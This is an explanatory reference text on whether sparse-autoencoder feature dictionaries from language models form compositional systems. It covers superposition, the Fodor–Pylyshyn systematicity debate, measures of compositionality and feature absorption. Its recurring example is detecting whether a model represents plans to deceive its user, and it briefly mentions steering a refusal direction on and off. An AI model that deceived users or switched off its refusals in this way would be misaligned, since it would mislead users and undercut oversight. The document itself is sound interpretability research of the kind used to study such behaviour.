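# When a Set of Learned Features Is a Compositional System and Not Just a List

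## Features, dictionaries and compositional systems

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its main methods produces a long list of learned features, which are properties that the network itself represents and uses, such as a topic, the grammatical number of a noun or the presence of a lie. For any piece of text, researchers can look up which features appear to be active and how strongly. If "model" and "user" trade places in the sentence "the model plans to deceive the user", the deceiver becomes the victim, but the words and concepts stay the same. The list of active features could therefore be identical for both sentences, even though anyone responsible for the model would want to know which situation it was representing.

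A bag of features is a representation that records which features are present and how strongly, but not their order or roles. Philosophers dispute the exact meaning of "compositional", but in a compositional system the parts combine by a general rule, so "model", "user" and "deceive" can be combined to represent either the model deceiving the user or the user deceiving the model. The labels on a list of features are poor evidence of whether the list belongs to such a system, because that depends on how the network stores its features and how researchers extract them.

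### Activations as sums of directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, often with thousands of coordinates. The network's activations are the values of these coordinates while it runs. The network transforms the vectors in a series of layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a basic layer as multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adding a constant vector and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. Transformers, the usual design for language models, alternate such layers with attention layers, which mix information across token positions. The layers read from and write to one running vector per position, called the residual stream, and feature lists often describe the residual stream at one layer.

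The simplest guess about how a network represents concepts is that each neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer, stands for one concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and noted that it is easy to understand. Some neurons in image-recognition networks fit this description, responding to curves and little else. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that in large language models neurons rarely match a clean feature and most respond to several unrelated things. Brains seem to be similar. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of the neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, which also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

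Most current work therefore looks for features in directions, which may run at an angle to all the neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode many concepts in this way. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, take from earlier work, an activation vector x is a weighted sum:

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and the nonnegative number fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", is a familiar sign of such structure. Elhage and colleagues stress that the hypothesis requires only the map from feature strengths to activations to be linear. The strengths themselves may be very complicated functions of the text, such as whether a passage contains a lie.

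The sum does not encode order or role, and adding the terms in a different order gives the same result. If two sentences had the same features at the same strengths, their vectors would be identical, and no later computation on those vectors could distinguish the sentences.

### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but language models seem to represent far more than n concepts. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents concepts as nearly orthogonal directions that interfere with each other somewhat. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many more concepts than dimensions.

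Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks that compressed a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recovered it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly zero, the network stored more of them, but they interfered with one another. Storing the extra features required a ReLU in the recovery step, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small errors, and a purely linear network never stored them.

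Levine works through the case of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72° between neighbours. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting their sum onto direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because direction 2 points partly the same way. This error is tolerable, and the readings for the three absent features are all negative, so a ReLU removes them. The same geometry fails for pairs that are not neighbours. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.62, the highest of the five. Superposition works when features are sparse enough that such collisions are rare.

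Elhage and colleagues used toy networks to show that superposition can happen in a trained network, but they said it was unclear what else from the toy networks carries over to real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which superposition can be undone. If only s out of m features are active, on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions are typically enough for exact recovery. This assumes that the feature directions are known, but a trained network comes with no record of them, so researchers have to infer the directions and strengths together from samples of activations.

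The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit is a latent, and the full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary. Many papers also call the latents "features", but Bolik and colleagues keep the words apart because a latent is something the SAE learned, and it may or may not match a feature the original network uses.

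Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe the two steps of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and applies a ReLU, which gives one strength per latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, plus a penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths, that pushes most of them to zero.

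Here is the arithmetic for an invented case with two coordinates and three latents. The directions are (1, 0) for deception, (0, 1) for planning and (−0.6, −0.8) for recipes, with an offset of (1, 1). The encoder projects onto the same three directions and then subtracts 0.1 from each projection.

- The activation is (3, 2). Subtracting the offset leaves (2, 1).
- The projections onto the three directions are 2, 1 and −2. Subtracting 0.1 gives 1.9, 0.9 and −2.1, and the ReLU turns these into 1.9, 0.9 and 0.
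- The decoder computes (1, 1) + 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (2.9, 1.9), which misses the original by 0.1 in each coordinate.

A text about cooking might produce the activation (0.4, 0.2). In that case, only the recipe latent fires, at 0.9, and the decoder returns (0.46, 0.28). So three latents can share two dimensions, as long as recipes and deceptive plans rarely occur together. The first code, (1.9, 0.9, 0), means "deception, planning, no recipes", but it doesn't specify who is planning to deceive whom.

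Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

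The labels are a further source of error. Another language model usually writes them after seeing texts on which a latent fires. Cunningham and colleagues scored such labels by how well they predicted the latent's activity on other text. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, one was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", which sounds as if it concerns roles, but the label scored −0.11 and so had no predictive value. Latents need interpretation even in good cases. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the word "growing" in a passage where only four latents were active. The top two captured that the word is the "-ing" form of "grow", and the four together gave a fair account of its part in the text. Normally more latents fire, and some are hard to connect with the meaning at all.

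A dictionary may still capture the difference between the two deception sentences. A transformer has a separate vector for each token, so listing the features at each position may preserve some of the order that is lost when they are pooled over the whole sentence. A latent can also be more specific than a single concept. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an SAE trained on 2,000 prompts of one narrow type, in which one person gives something to another. For individual names, some latents fired much more when the name was the recipient than when it was the giver. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests SAEs against concepts that pair a grammatical position with a word, such as "actor as subject". A dictionary with an entry for "the model as deceiver" would separate the two sentences, but only by listing the combination as one more item. If every pairing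 of deceiver and victim needed its own entry, the list would grow without showing any rule for forming the pairs. How networks mark who does what, known as binding, is a separate question.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) illustrates the choice between listing combinations and building them from parts with a toy example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on coding in the brain. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen objects, and each unit is either on or off. A later unit reads the code linearly, firing if a weighted sum of the units below it exceeds a threshold.

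The first code has sixteen units, one for each pair of colour and shape. A later unit can select any set of objects by putting weight 1 on the units for those objects and 0 on the rest. For example, it can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. The code can also represent two objects at once without ambiguity, since each has its own unit.

"Red" is readable from this code although no unit stands for red. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, could do it with perfect accuracy by putting a weight of 1 on each of the four red units and using a threshold of 0.5. Olah argues that the code should still not count as having a red feature, because the probe has to be shown each red object to learn those weights. If it is trained only on red circles, triangles and squares, it has no reason to give a positive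 weight to the separate unit for red stars, which was never on for the red training examples. The grouping into "red" came from the probe's training labels. The network may form the same group in a later layer, but as Levine points out, a successful probe may pick up a mere correlation. Showing that the network uses a direction requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on behaviour.

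Olah prefers the second code, at least for interpretability. It has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red square switches on "red" and "square". A probe for red trained only on circles, triangles and squares also works on stars, because the same unit is on each time. However, no later unit can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. The sums black + circle and white + triangle would both have to be above its threshold, and white + circle and black + triangle both at or below it, which is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total. The code also can't distinguish a red circle with a green square from a red square with a green circle, because both switch on "red", "green", "circle" and "square". This is a small version of the deception problem, since the parts are all correct but the information about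 how they are paired is lost.

A third code needs only four units, because four on-off units have exactly sixteen patterns, one for each colour-shape pair. Olah describes it as maximal superposition and points out that it again treats each pair as one indivisible item. Most colours and shapes are no longer linearly readable. Suppose red circle is 1100, red square is 0011, green circle is 1010 and green square is 0101. The two red patterns add up to 1111, and so do the two green ones, so by the same argument as before no weighted sum can put both red objects above a threshold and both green ones below it. Showing two objects together switches on the units of both. Since every pattern already stands for an object, the result always looks like a single object, either one of the two or a third.

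The fourth code mixes the strategies. Colours share one group of units and shapes share another. In Olah's example, A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. The individual units are confusing because a unit such as A takes part in more than one colour, but a direction across the units can pick out a single colour. If a third unit, C, completes the colour group, then weights of 1 on A and B, −1 on C and a threshold of 1.5 read out green, whatever the shape. An SAE on a real network is meant to find codes of roughly this kind and return "green" and "square" as its latents. It might instead return "green square", or a mix of the two kinds, and the reconstruction could be just as good.

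### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah's main claim is that these codes differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, rather than along the single scale from local to distributed on which people often place them. The two draw on the same limited resource, so a code that lets features combine freely can represent fewer of them. A set of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the code needs a different pattern for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, so n cannot be larger than m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and m units can represent up to 2ᵐ of them, although recovering them then takes a nonlinear step.

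Sparsity allows a compromise. If at most two of twenty features are ever active, there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible combinations. Eight binary units can represent these because they have 256 patterns, whereas twenty features that combined freely would need twenty units. The saving comes from the combinations that never occur, though having enough patterns does not guarantee that a later unit can read them easily. Olah's note is informal and covers only binary units, while real activations are continuous. The pentagon suggests that the tension remains with continuous activations, since its code also broke down when certain pairs of features were active together.

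When a dictionary has millions of entries and the network it came from has only thousands of dimensions, the entries cannot all be freely combinable parts. Any claim that they compose can apply only to combinations of a few entries at a time, and interference may become harmful when a combination is unusual.

### Parts, combinations and use

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that manipulating them changed what the model wrote. They also warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. These results concern only one part of the claim "the model plans to deceive the user". To support the whole claim, we also need to know how the network combines deception with a deceiver and a victim, and whether it does so in the same way for other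 deceivers and victims.

How the network uses a combination of features is a separate question from how the features combine. It might use the combination to write a thriller, summarise a news report or choose its own next action. We can also learn how a network uses a feature without learning much about how that feature combines with others. Levine cites experiments by Arditi and colleagues on several chat models, in which adding a single direction to the residual stream turned refusals on and subtracting it turned them off. The experiments give strong evidence about how the models use that direction, but little evidence about how it combines with others.

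In the eight-unit code for coloured shapes, a red square switches on the units for "red" and "square". If two later units each connect to both with a weight of 1, one with a threshold of 1.5 fires only for red squares, while one with a threshold of 0.5 fires for anything that is red or square. The two later units combine the same parts in the same way and differ only in their thresholds, which no list of the lower layer's features contains.

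## Stating the claim and what a mere list would predict

In the weakest sense, features compose if any of them can be active alongside the others. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have required more. The best-known statement of their requirements comes from a dispute in the late 1980s over whether neural networks could model the mind.

### Constituents, productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared two kinds of theory of the mind. "Classical" theories hold that the mind manipulates structured symbols, much as a digital computer does. "Connectionist" theories describe it as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only classical theories build complex representations from constituents, parts that are themselves representations. In classical theories, the meaning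 of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. Mental processes also respond to this arrangement, so a single operation can apply to every representation of a given form.

They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, so the same operation takes it from "C and D" to C. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A", and it needs further nodes with their own connection to get from "C and D" to C. The node labelled "A and B" has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the machine would run in exactly the same way under different labels. Likewise, a dictionary latent labelled "the model as deceiver" may be a single indivisible item even though its label has several words.

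Fodor and Pylyshyn gave several arguments that thought has constituents. The argument from productivity is that a finite mind can in principle form an unlimited number of thoughts, which it could only do by building them from reusable parts. Some connectionists denied that the number is unlimited, since people soon lose track of nested sentences such as "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, the fact that people who have some abilities also have certain related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because you can learn any part of a phrase book without learning the rest. Systematicity is also easier than productivity to test on a language model, because the model can only read a limited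 amount of text at a time.

A sentence's parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding the idiom "kicked the bucket", which is why Fodor and Pylyshyn treated idioms as exceptions to compositionality.

They also considered a proposal that closely resembles a modern feature list. A network might represent "John loves Mary" as the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, where each item is one primitive feature. This separates the sentence from "Mary loves John", but it fails when there are two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" gets the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would fix this case, but the number of features would approach the number of sentences. "John-subject" would also be no more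 closely related to "John-object" than to "has a handle", so the list wouldn't explain why anyone who can represent John in one role can represent him in the other.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) similarly doubt that language models have a separate feature for every pairing of a word and a position, because the models would need a very large vocabulary of features. This argument is weaker for simple pairings than for whole clauses. Fifty thousand words in five roles make 250,000 pairs, far fewer than the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Size alone can't rule out a list of pairs, so researchers have to test whether the pairs share parts.

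### Structure without separate pieces

Paul Smolensky answered that a vector can have constituents without containing them as separate pieces. In his scheme, the network combines a vector for each filler, such as "John", with a vector for its role, such as "subject", and adds the results. No group of coordinates represents only "John", but under suitable conditions a linear operation recovers whatever fills the subject role.

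Tim van Gelder gave a more general version of the answer. A written sentence is compositional by concatenation, since it contains its words. He argued that a system can also be functionally compositional, if general procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. David Chalmers trained a network to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive version, without first recovering the sentence's parts. Chalmers also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proved too much, because they accepted that a network could implement a classical machine, and such a network would have the structure they said networks lacked.

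Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that constituents must have causal effects. A word on a machine's tape can cause the machine's next step. They argued that the parts are not actually present in Smolensky's vectors, and that a mathematician's ability to recover them does not explain what the network does. Smolensky continued to develop his proposal, but Fodor still rejected it in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). *Systematicity redux* describes the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of thought, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical system, it is not an alternative to one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as answers, including Smolensky's and Chalmers's, but concludes that it was generally unclear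 whether they met the challenge.

The demand for causal work matters to people who study trained networks because they can test whether the parts of a representation affect what a network does, without deciding whether the network counts as classical. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, report editing a network's internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moved from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is the kind of evidence needed to answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, although a classicist could still say that the network merely implements a symbol system.

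Olah uses "composition" in a weaker sense. In his eight-unit code for coloured shapes, colours and shapes compose because any colour can appear with any shape, even though the code does not record which colour goes with which shape when there are two objects. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, connect this limitation to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Wattenberg and Viégas also describe how a dictionary could make a structured network look like a list. Suppose the network represents an ordered pair (x, y) as x + Ay, where A is a fixed random matrix that marks the second position. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn two directions for each feature, one for each position, and list them as separate latents. Only someone who knew or could estimate A would see that it relates the two directions in the same way for every feature. The case is idealised,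 and they leave open how often it occurs in real networks.

### Why the bare definition is too easy to meet

A common definition of compositionality, which covers both the strong and weak senses, is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. This requires only that some function map the meanings of the parts and the structure to the meaning of the whole, and Wlodek Zadrozny argued in 1994 that this is hardly a restriction. He showed how to turn any assignment of meanings to expressions into a compositional one from which the original meanings can be recovered.

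A simpler construction than his illustrates the idea. Each expression's new meaning is a pair made up of its spelling and its old meaning. The combining function joins the spellings of two expressions, looks up the old meaning of the result in a complete table, and returns the joined spelling with that meaning. The new meaning of "kicked the bucket" is then a function of the new meanings of "kicked" and "the bucket", although nobody could work it out without the table.

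Critics replied that this concerns new meanings rather than the original ones. If the original meanings are compositional, replacing a word with an exact synonym must leave the meaning of the whole unchanged. A language could fail this requirement, but the new meanings meet it automatically because no two expressions have the same spelling, so there are no synonyms to swap.

This reply works for languages, but it defends claims about networks less well. Different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation vector, so a network has few exact synonyms to test. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, makes the corresponding point about learned representations. If every input breaks down into parts in a unique way, some combining function can always rebuild every representation perfectly by returning the correct one for each pair of parts.

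One remedy is to decide in advance which combining functions are allowed. Another is to allow any function but count the information needed to specify it. Each has led to a formal measure.

### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas's measure, tree reconstruction error (TRE), applies when researchers already know how each input is built, for instance that an object is a red square. They choose a distance δ and a combining function ∗, and then search for the vectors that would serve best as the parts. For inputs with two parts, the error is

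TRE = min (1/n) Σ δ(r(x), vₐ ∗ v_b)

Here r(x) is the network's representation of input x, which has parts a and b, and vₐ and v_b are the vectors assigned to those parts. The sum runs over all n inputs, and the minimum is over all possible assignments of vectors. For larger structures, ∗ is applied at each branch of a tree. An error of zero means that the part vectors and the rule reproduce every representation exactly.

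For example, suppose a network represents a red circle as (3, 1), a red square as (3, 2), a green circle as (5, 1) and a green square as (5, 2). If the combining function ∗ is addition, the vectors (3, 0) for red, (5, 0) for green, (0, 1) for circle and (0, 2) for square give an error of zero. If the green square is instead (5, 6), no vectors for the four parts can produce all four objects by addition, and the smallest possible average error is 1. The error returns to zero if the combining function may also multiply coordinates of the two parts. The researcher's choice of allowed functions therefore determines whether the green square is an exception or follows the rule.

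Addition cannot represent order, so Andreas used a different function, a ∗ b = Aa + Bb, for a communication game in which one network described a pair of coloured shapes to another. The learned matrices A and B let the same part contribute differently in each position. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a related measure to phrases in language models. It takes the vectors for the two halves of a phrase from the model and looks for the function, within a stated class, whose output is closest to the vector for the whole phrase. A low error therefore supports a claim about that class of functions.

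Some representations are easier to break down than others, whatever parts one proposes. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for this by dividing the error for an image's real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. A ratio near 1 would mean the real attributes did no better than the random ones.

Andreas tested the measure on two-word phrases, with addition as the rule. Phrases with higher errors tended to get lower human ratings for compositionality, but the correlation was only −0.34. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. He also trained 100 pairs of networks in the communication game. Codes with lower errors had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects, but they also tended to perform worse overall. Many of the low-error codes came from networks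 with a trivial strategy, such as sending the same message whatever they saw. A constant message is easy to rebuild from parts because it carries no information. Some codes with high errors also generalised well to new objects.

### Counting the cost of the rule

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, allow any combining function but take its complexity into account. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. They define the compositionality of a set of representations Z as

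C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

W is a set of "sentences", one for each representation, written in whatever strings of discrete symbols give the shortest overall description of Z. K(Z|W) is the length of the program needed to produce Z from the sentences. This program includes the function that turns sentences into vectors and the corrections for its errors. K(Z) is that length plus the length needed to describe the sentences and their language. The score is high when the representations express a lot but a short function can build them from the sentences. A constant representation scores low because it expresses almost nothing, so the score avoids the problem of trivial messages in Andreas's game.

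Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions represents each combination of 10 colours and 10 shapes as a vector. If the 100 vectors have nothing in common, the function that maps combinations to vectors must store all of them, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. If each vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the function needs only 20 vectors, or 2,000 numbers, plus a short instruction to add them.

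Exceptions make the description longer. A network might represent red octagons in a special way because they are usually stop signs. Correcting an arbitrary exception takes up to 100 more numbers and a note of which pair it applies to, so five exceptions bring the total to about 2,500 numbers, and eighty would eliminate the saving. Corrections take fewer bits when the prediction is nearly right.

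To compute the scores, suppose there are 10,000 activations, every pair is equally common, each number takes 16 bits, and the function makes no errors. Naming one of 100 pairs takes about 6.6 bits, so the sentences take about 66,000 bits in total.

| How the function builds the vectors | Cost of the function | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each pair | 160,000 bits | 1.4 |
| Colour plus shape | 32,000 bits | 3.1 |
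| Colour plus shape, with five exceptions | 40,000 bits | 2.7 |

The exact scores depend on the number of activations and the precision, but their order does not. The gap between a table and a sum widens quickly as sentences get longer. With ten options for each of five attributes, a table would need 100,000 vectors and a sum would need 50.

The sum also lets us calculate the other 81 vectors if we know those for the circle in all ten colours and all ten shapes in red, which are 19 different objects. The vector for the green square, for example, is the green circle's vector plus the red square's minus the red circle's. If the vectors were entries in an arbitrary table, we couldn't calculate the rest from those 19.

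The main practical difficulty is that nobody can compute C(Z) exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial data whose generating rules they knew, but for trained networks they only estimated a simpler version in which the sentences are given in advance. In one experiment, the language that networks developed under ordinary training to communicate about objects received the lowest possible score of 1, meaning that it mapped messages to objects entirely arbitrarily. Their definition also covers only discrete parts, whereas latents have continuous strengths. Even if a researcher can rebuild a layer from a short description in terms of colour and shape vectors, the next layer may use that layer in some other way, so the measure does not show that the parts do the causal work Fodor and McLaughlin require.

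### Six conditions

The older dispute, the formal measures and current work on features together suggest six conditions for judging a dictionary. We chose this set ourselves, and no single author proposes all six. For each condition, we can ask what we would expect to find if the dictionary were a mere list.

1. Genuine parts. The network represents and uses the entries as units, and they are not just convenient pieces for rebuilding its activations. A list can meet this condition, since a list of real features is still a list. If the entries were only convenient pieces, we would expect a different training run or dictionary size to divide the activations differently, and changes to single entries to have no effects that match their labels.

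2. Repeated relations. The same relation between features appears in many places. In the example above, the step from circle to square is the same vector for every colour. In a mere list, the step for red would tell us nothing about the step for green, and such differences would be no more alike than those between randomly matched entries.

3. A rule of combination. A stated rule predicts the effect of several features together from the effects of each one. The rule may be addition, or it may include interactions, as long as they follow a pattern. If there is no rule, someone has to measure each combination separately. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds its latents by design, so the fact that a dictionary rebuilds activations as sums says nothing about whether the network combines them by addition in its later computations.

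4. Roles. The network represents which filler occupies which role, and it reuses the filler and the role across different pairings. A list could separate the two deception sentences with entries such as "model as deceiver", but learning how the network represents the model as deceiver would then be no help in finding how it represents the model as victim.

5. Selection across layers. Features in one layer determine which features become active in later layers, according to rules that hold for whole classes of features. Features in any network affect later features, so individual connections are not enough. With a mere list, a researcher could draw up a table of which feature excites or suppresses which, but adding a new feature to a known class would not let anyone predict its connections.

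6. Success in new combinations. The parts and rules still work for combinations that the researchers did not use to find them. This is the closest of the six to systematicity. A mere list gives no basis for predicting an unseen combination, so predictions should do no better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that every new combination resembles the average of the known ones. The test is only informative if the network can handle the new combinations in the first place.

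### From list to grammar

The conditions allow four grades of claim. The grades are also this reference's own and are not an established scale.

| Grade | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| List | The entries describe the activations. They may be genuine parts, but nothing general is known about how they relate or combine. |
| Organised list | The entries are genuine parts, and some relations repeat across many of them. |
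| Compositional code | Genuine parts combine by a general rule that also holds for new combinations. If the claim concerns who does what, the code must also represent roles. |
| Grammar of computation | The features form a compositional code, and rules over classes of features describe which ones later layers combine, block or select. |

An organised list can be useful even if it does not compose. A library catalogue puts related books together, but two neighbouring entries do not combine to describe a third book. Similarly, latents for different cities might lie close together, or differ from the latents for their countries in a consistent way, even if no rule determines what happens when two of them are active together.

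A set of features can meet a condition for a higher grade while failing one for a lower grade. Olah's eight-unit code for coloured shapes has genuine parts and a simple rule that covers every colour and shape, so it is a compositional code for one object at a time. With two objects, it fails the condition on roles. Another network might have clear rules for how some features suppress others in later layers, but no rule that predicts unfamiliar combinations. It would meet the condition on selection without being a compositional code. A single grade would hide these differences, so anyone making a claim about a dictionary should state which conditions the dictionary meets, for which features and over what range of inputs.

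## Checking that the entries are parts

Five of the six conditions concern how a dictionary's entries relate or combine. Tests of those conditions can mislead if the entries are the wrong units, so the first test checks the entries themselves. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "green", "square" and "green square", and only the last one fires on a text about a green square. The activation may contain both green and square, with the SAE using one latent instead of two to reconstruct it, but someone looking at the latents might conclude that "green" and "square" block each other inside the network.

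### Why one latent for a pair is cheaper

Neither the squared error nor the sparsity penalty in an SAE's training loss depends on whether the latents match the features the network uses.

Suppose a network represents planning and deception along two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1 when present. Out of 100 passages, 38 involve both, one involves only planning, one involves only deception, and 60 involve neither. A dictionary with one latent for each concept rebuilds every passage exactly, and the latents' strengths across all 100 passages add up to 38 × 2 + 2 = 78.

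Now replace both latents with one that points halfway between them. The sum of the two features has length √2, so this latent rebuilds a joint passage exactly with a strength of 1.41 instead of 2. On a passage with only one of the concepts, the best fit has a strength of 0.71 and leaves a squared error of 0.5. A third option is to keep the two single latents and add the pair. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the strengths, the losses are:

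| Dictionary | Latents | Sum of strengths | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, deception | 2 | 78 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Deceptive planning | 1 | 55.2 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Planning, deception, deceptive planning | 3 | 55.7 | 0 | 5.6 |

The single compound has a lower loss than the two correct latents even though it makes errors. It would have the higher loss if there were fewer than about 16 joint passages for each passage with planning alone (assuming deception alone is equally common). But the dictionary of three latents has a lower loss than the dictionary of two however rare the joint passages are, because the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is always shorter than their combined lengths. An SAE with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by adding compounds.

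An SAE can learn compounds even when the features are uncorrelated. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two for every object. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one per object. If the features have the same geometry as planning and deception, this reduces the penalty per object from 2 to 1.41. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active latents, k. In these, a compound takes up one of the k places instead of two.

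### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a large dictionary replace one broad latent from a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm, since anyone who finds both latents can combine them to recover the broad feature.

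Chanin and colleagues also describe a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call absorption. A latent appears to track a general feature but does not fire on some examples of it. On those examples, a more specific latent fires and supplies the general feature's direction along with its own. This happens because the features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature such as "the word 'short'" never occurs without a parent feature such as "starts with S".

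They first produced absorption in a toy setting, with four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Then they made one feature, the child, fire only when another, the parent, also fired. The parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The SAE learned a parent latent that switched off whenever the child was present, and a child latent whose direction was the sum of the two features.

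Reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption has the lower penalty. With one latent per feature, 5% of inputs need a total strength of 2 and another 20% need 1, which averages 0.30 per input. With absorption, every input that contains the parent needs a strength of 1, so the average is 0.25. This calculation follows Chanin and colleagues, who let the child latent's direction be longer than 1. If all directions must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the child latent needs a strength of 1.41 and the average is 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

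A weaker form appeared when the hierarchy was relaxed so that the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

The main example from a real model is a latent in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that looked like a detector for tokens starting with "S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter there and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for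 the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from that latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

They then built a general measure of absorption. They collected tokens whose first letter a probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter fired. A token counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably undercounts, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token.

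The network still represents and uses the first letter of "short" when the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, so the missing activation comes from the SAE. A researcher who looked only at when the latents fired might instead propose a rule that "short" suppresses "starts with S". When a noun's latent stops firing after someone adds an adjective, researchers likewise need to rule out the SAE as the cause.

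### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds directly by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE's latents instead of on a network's activations. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

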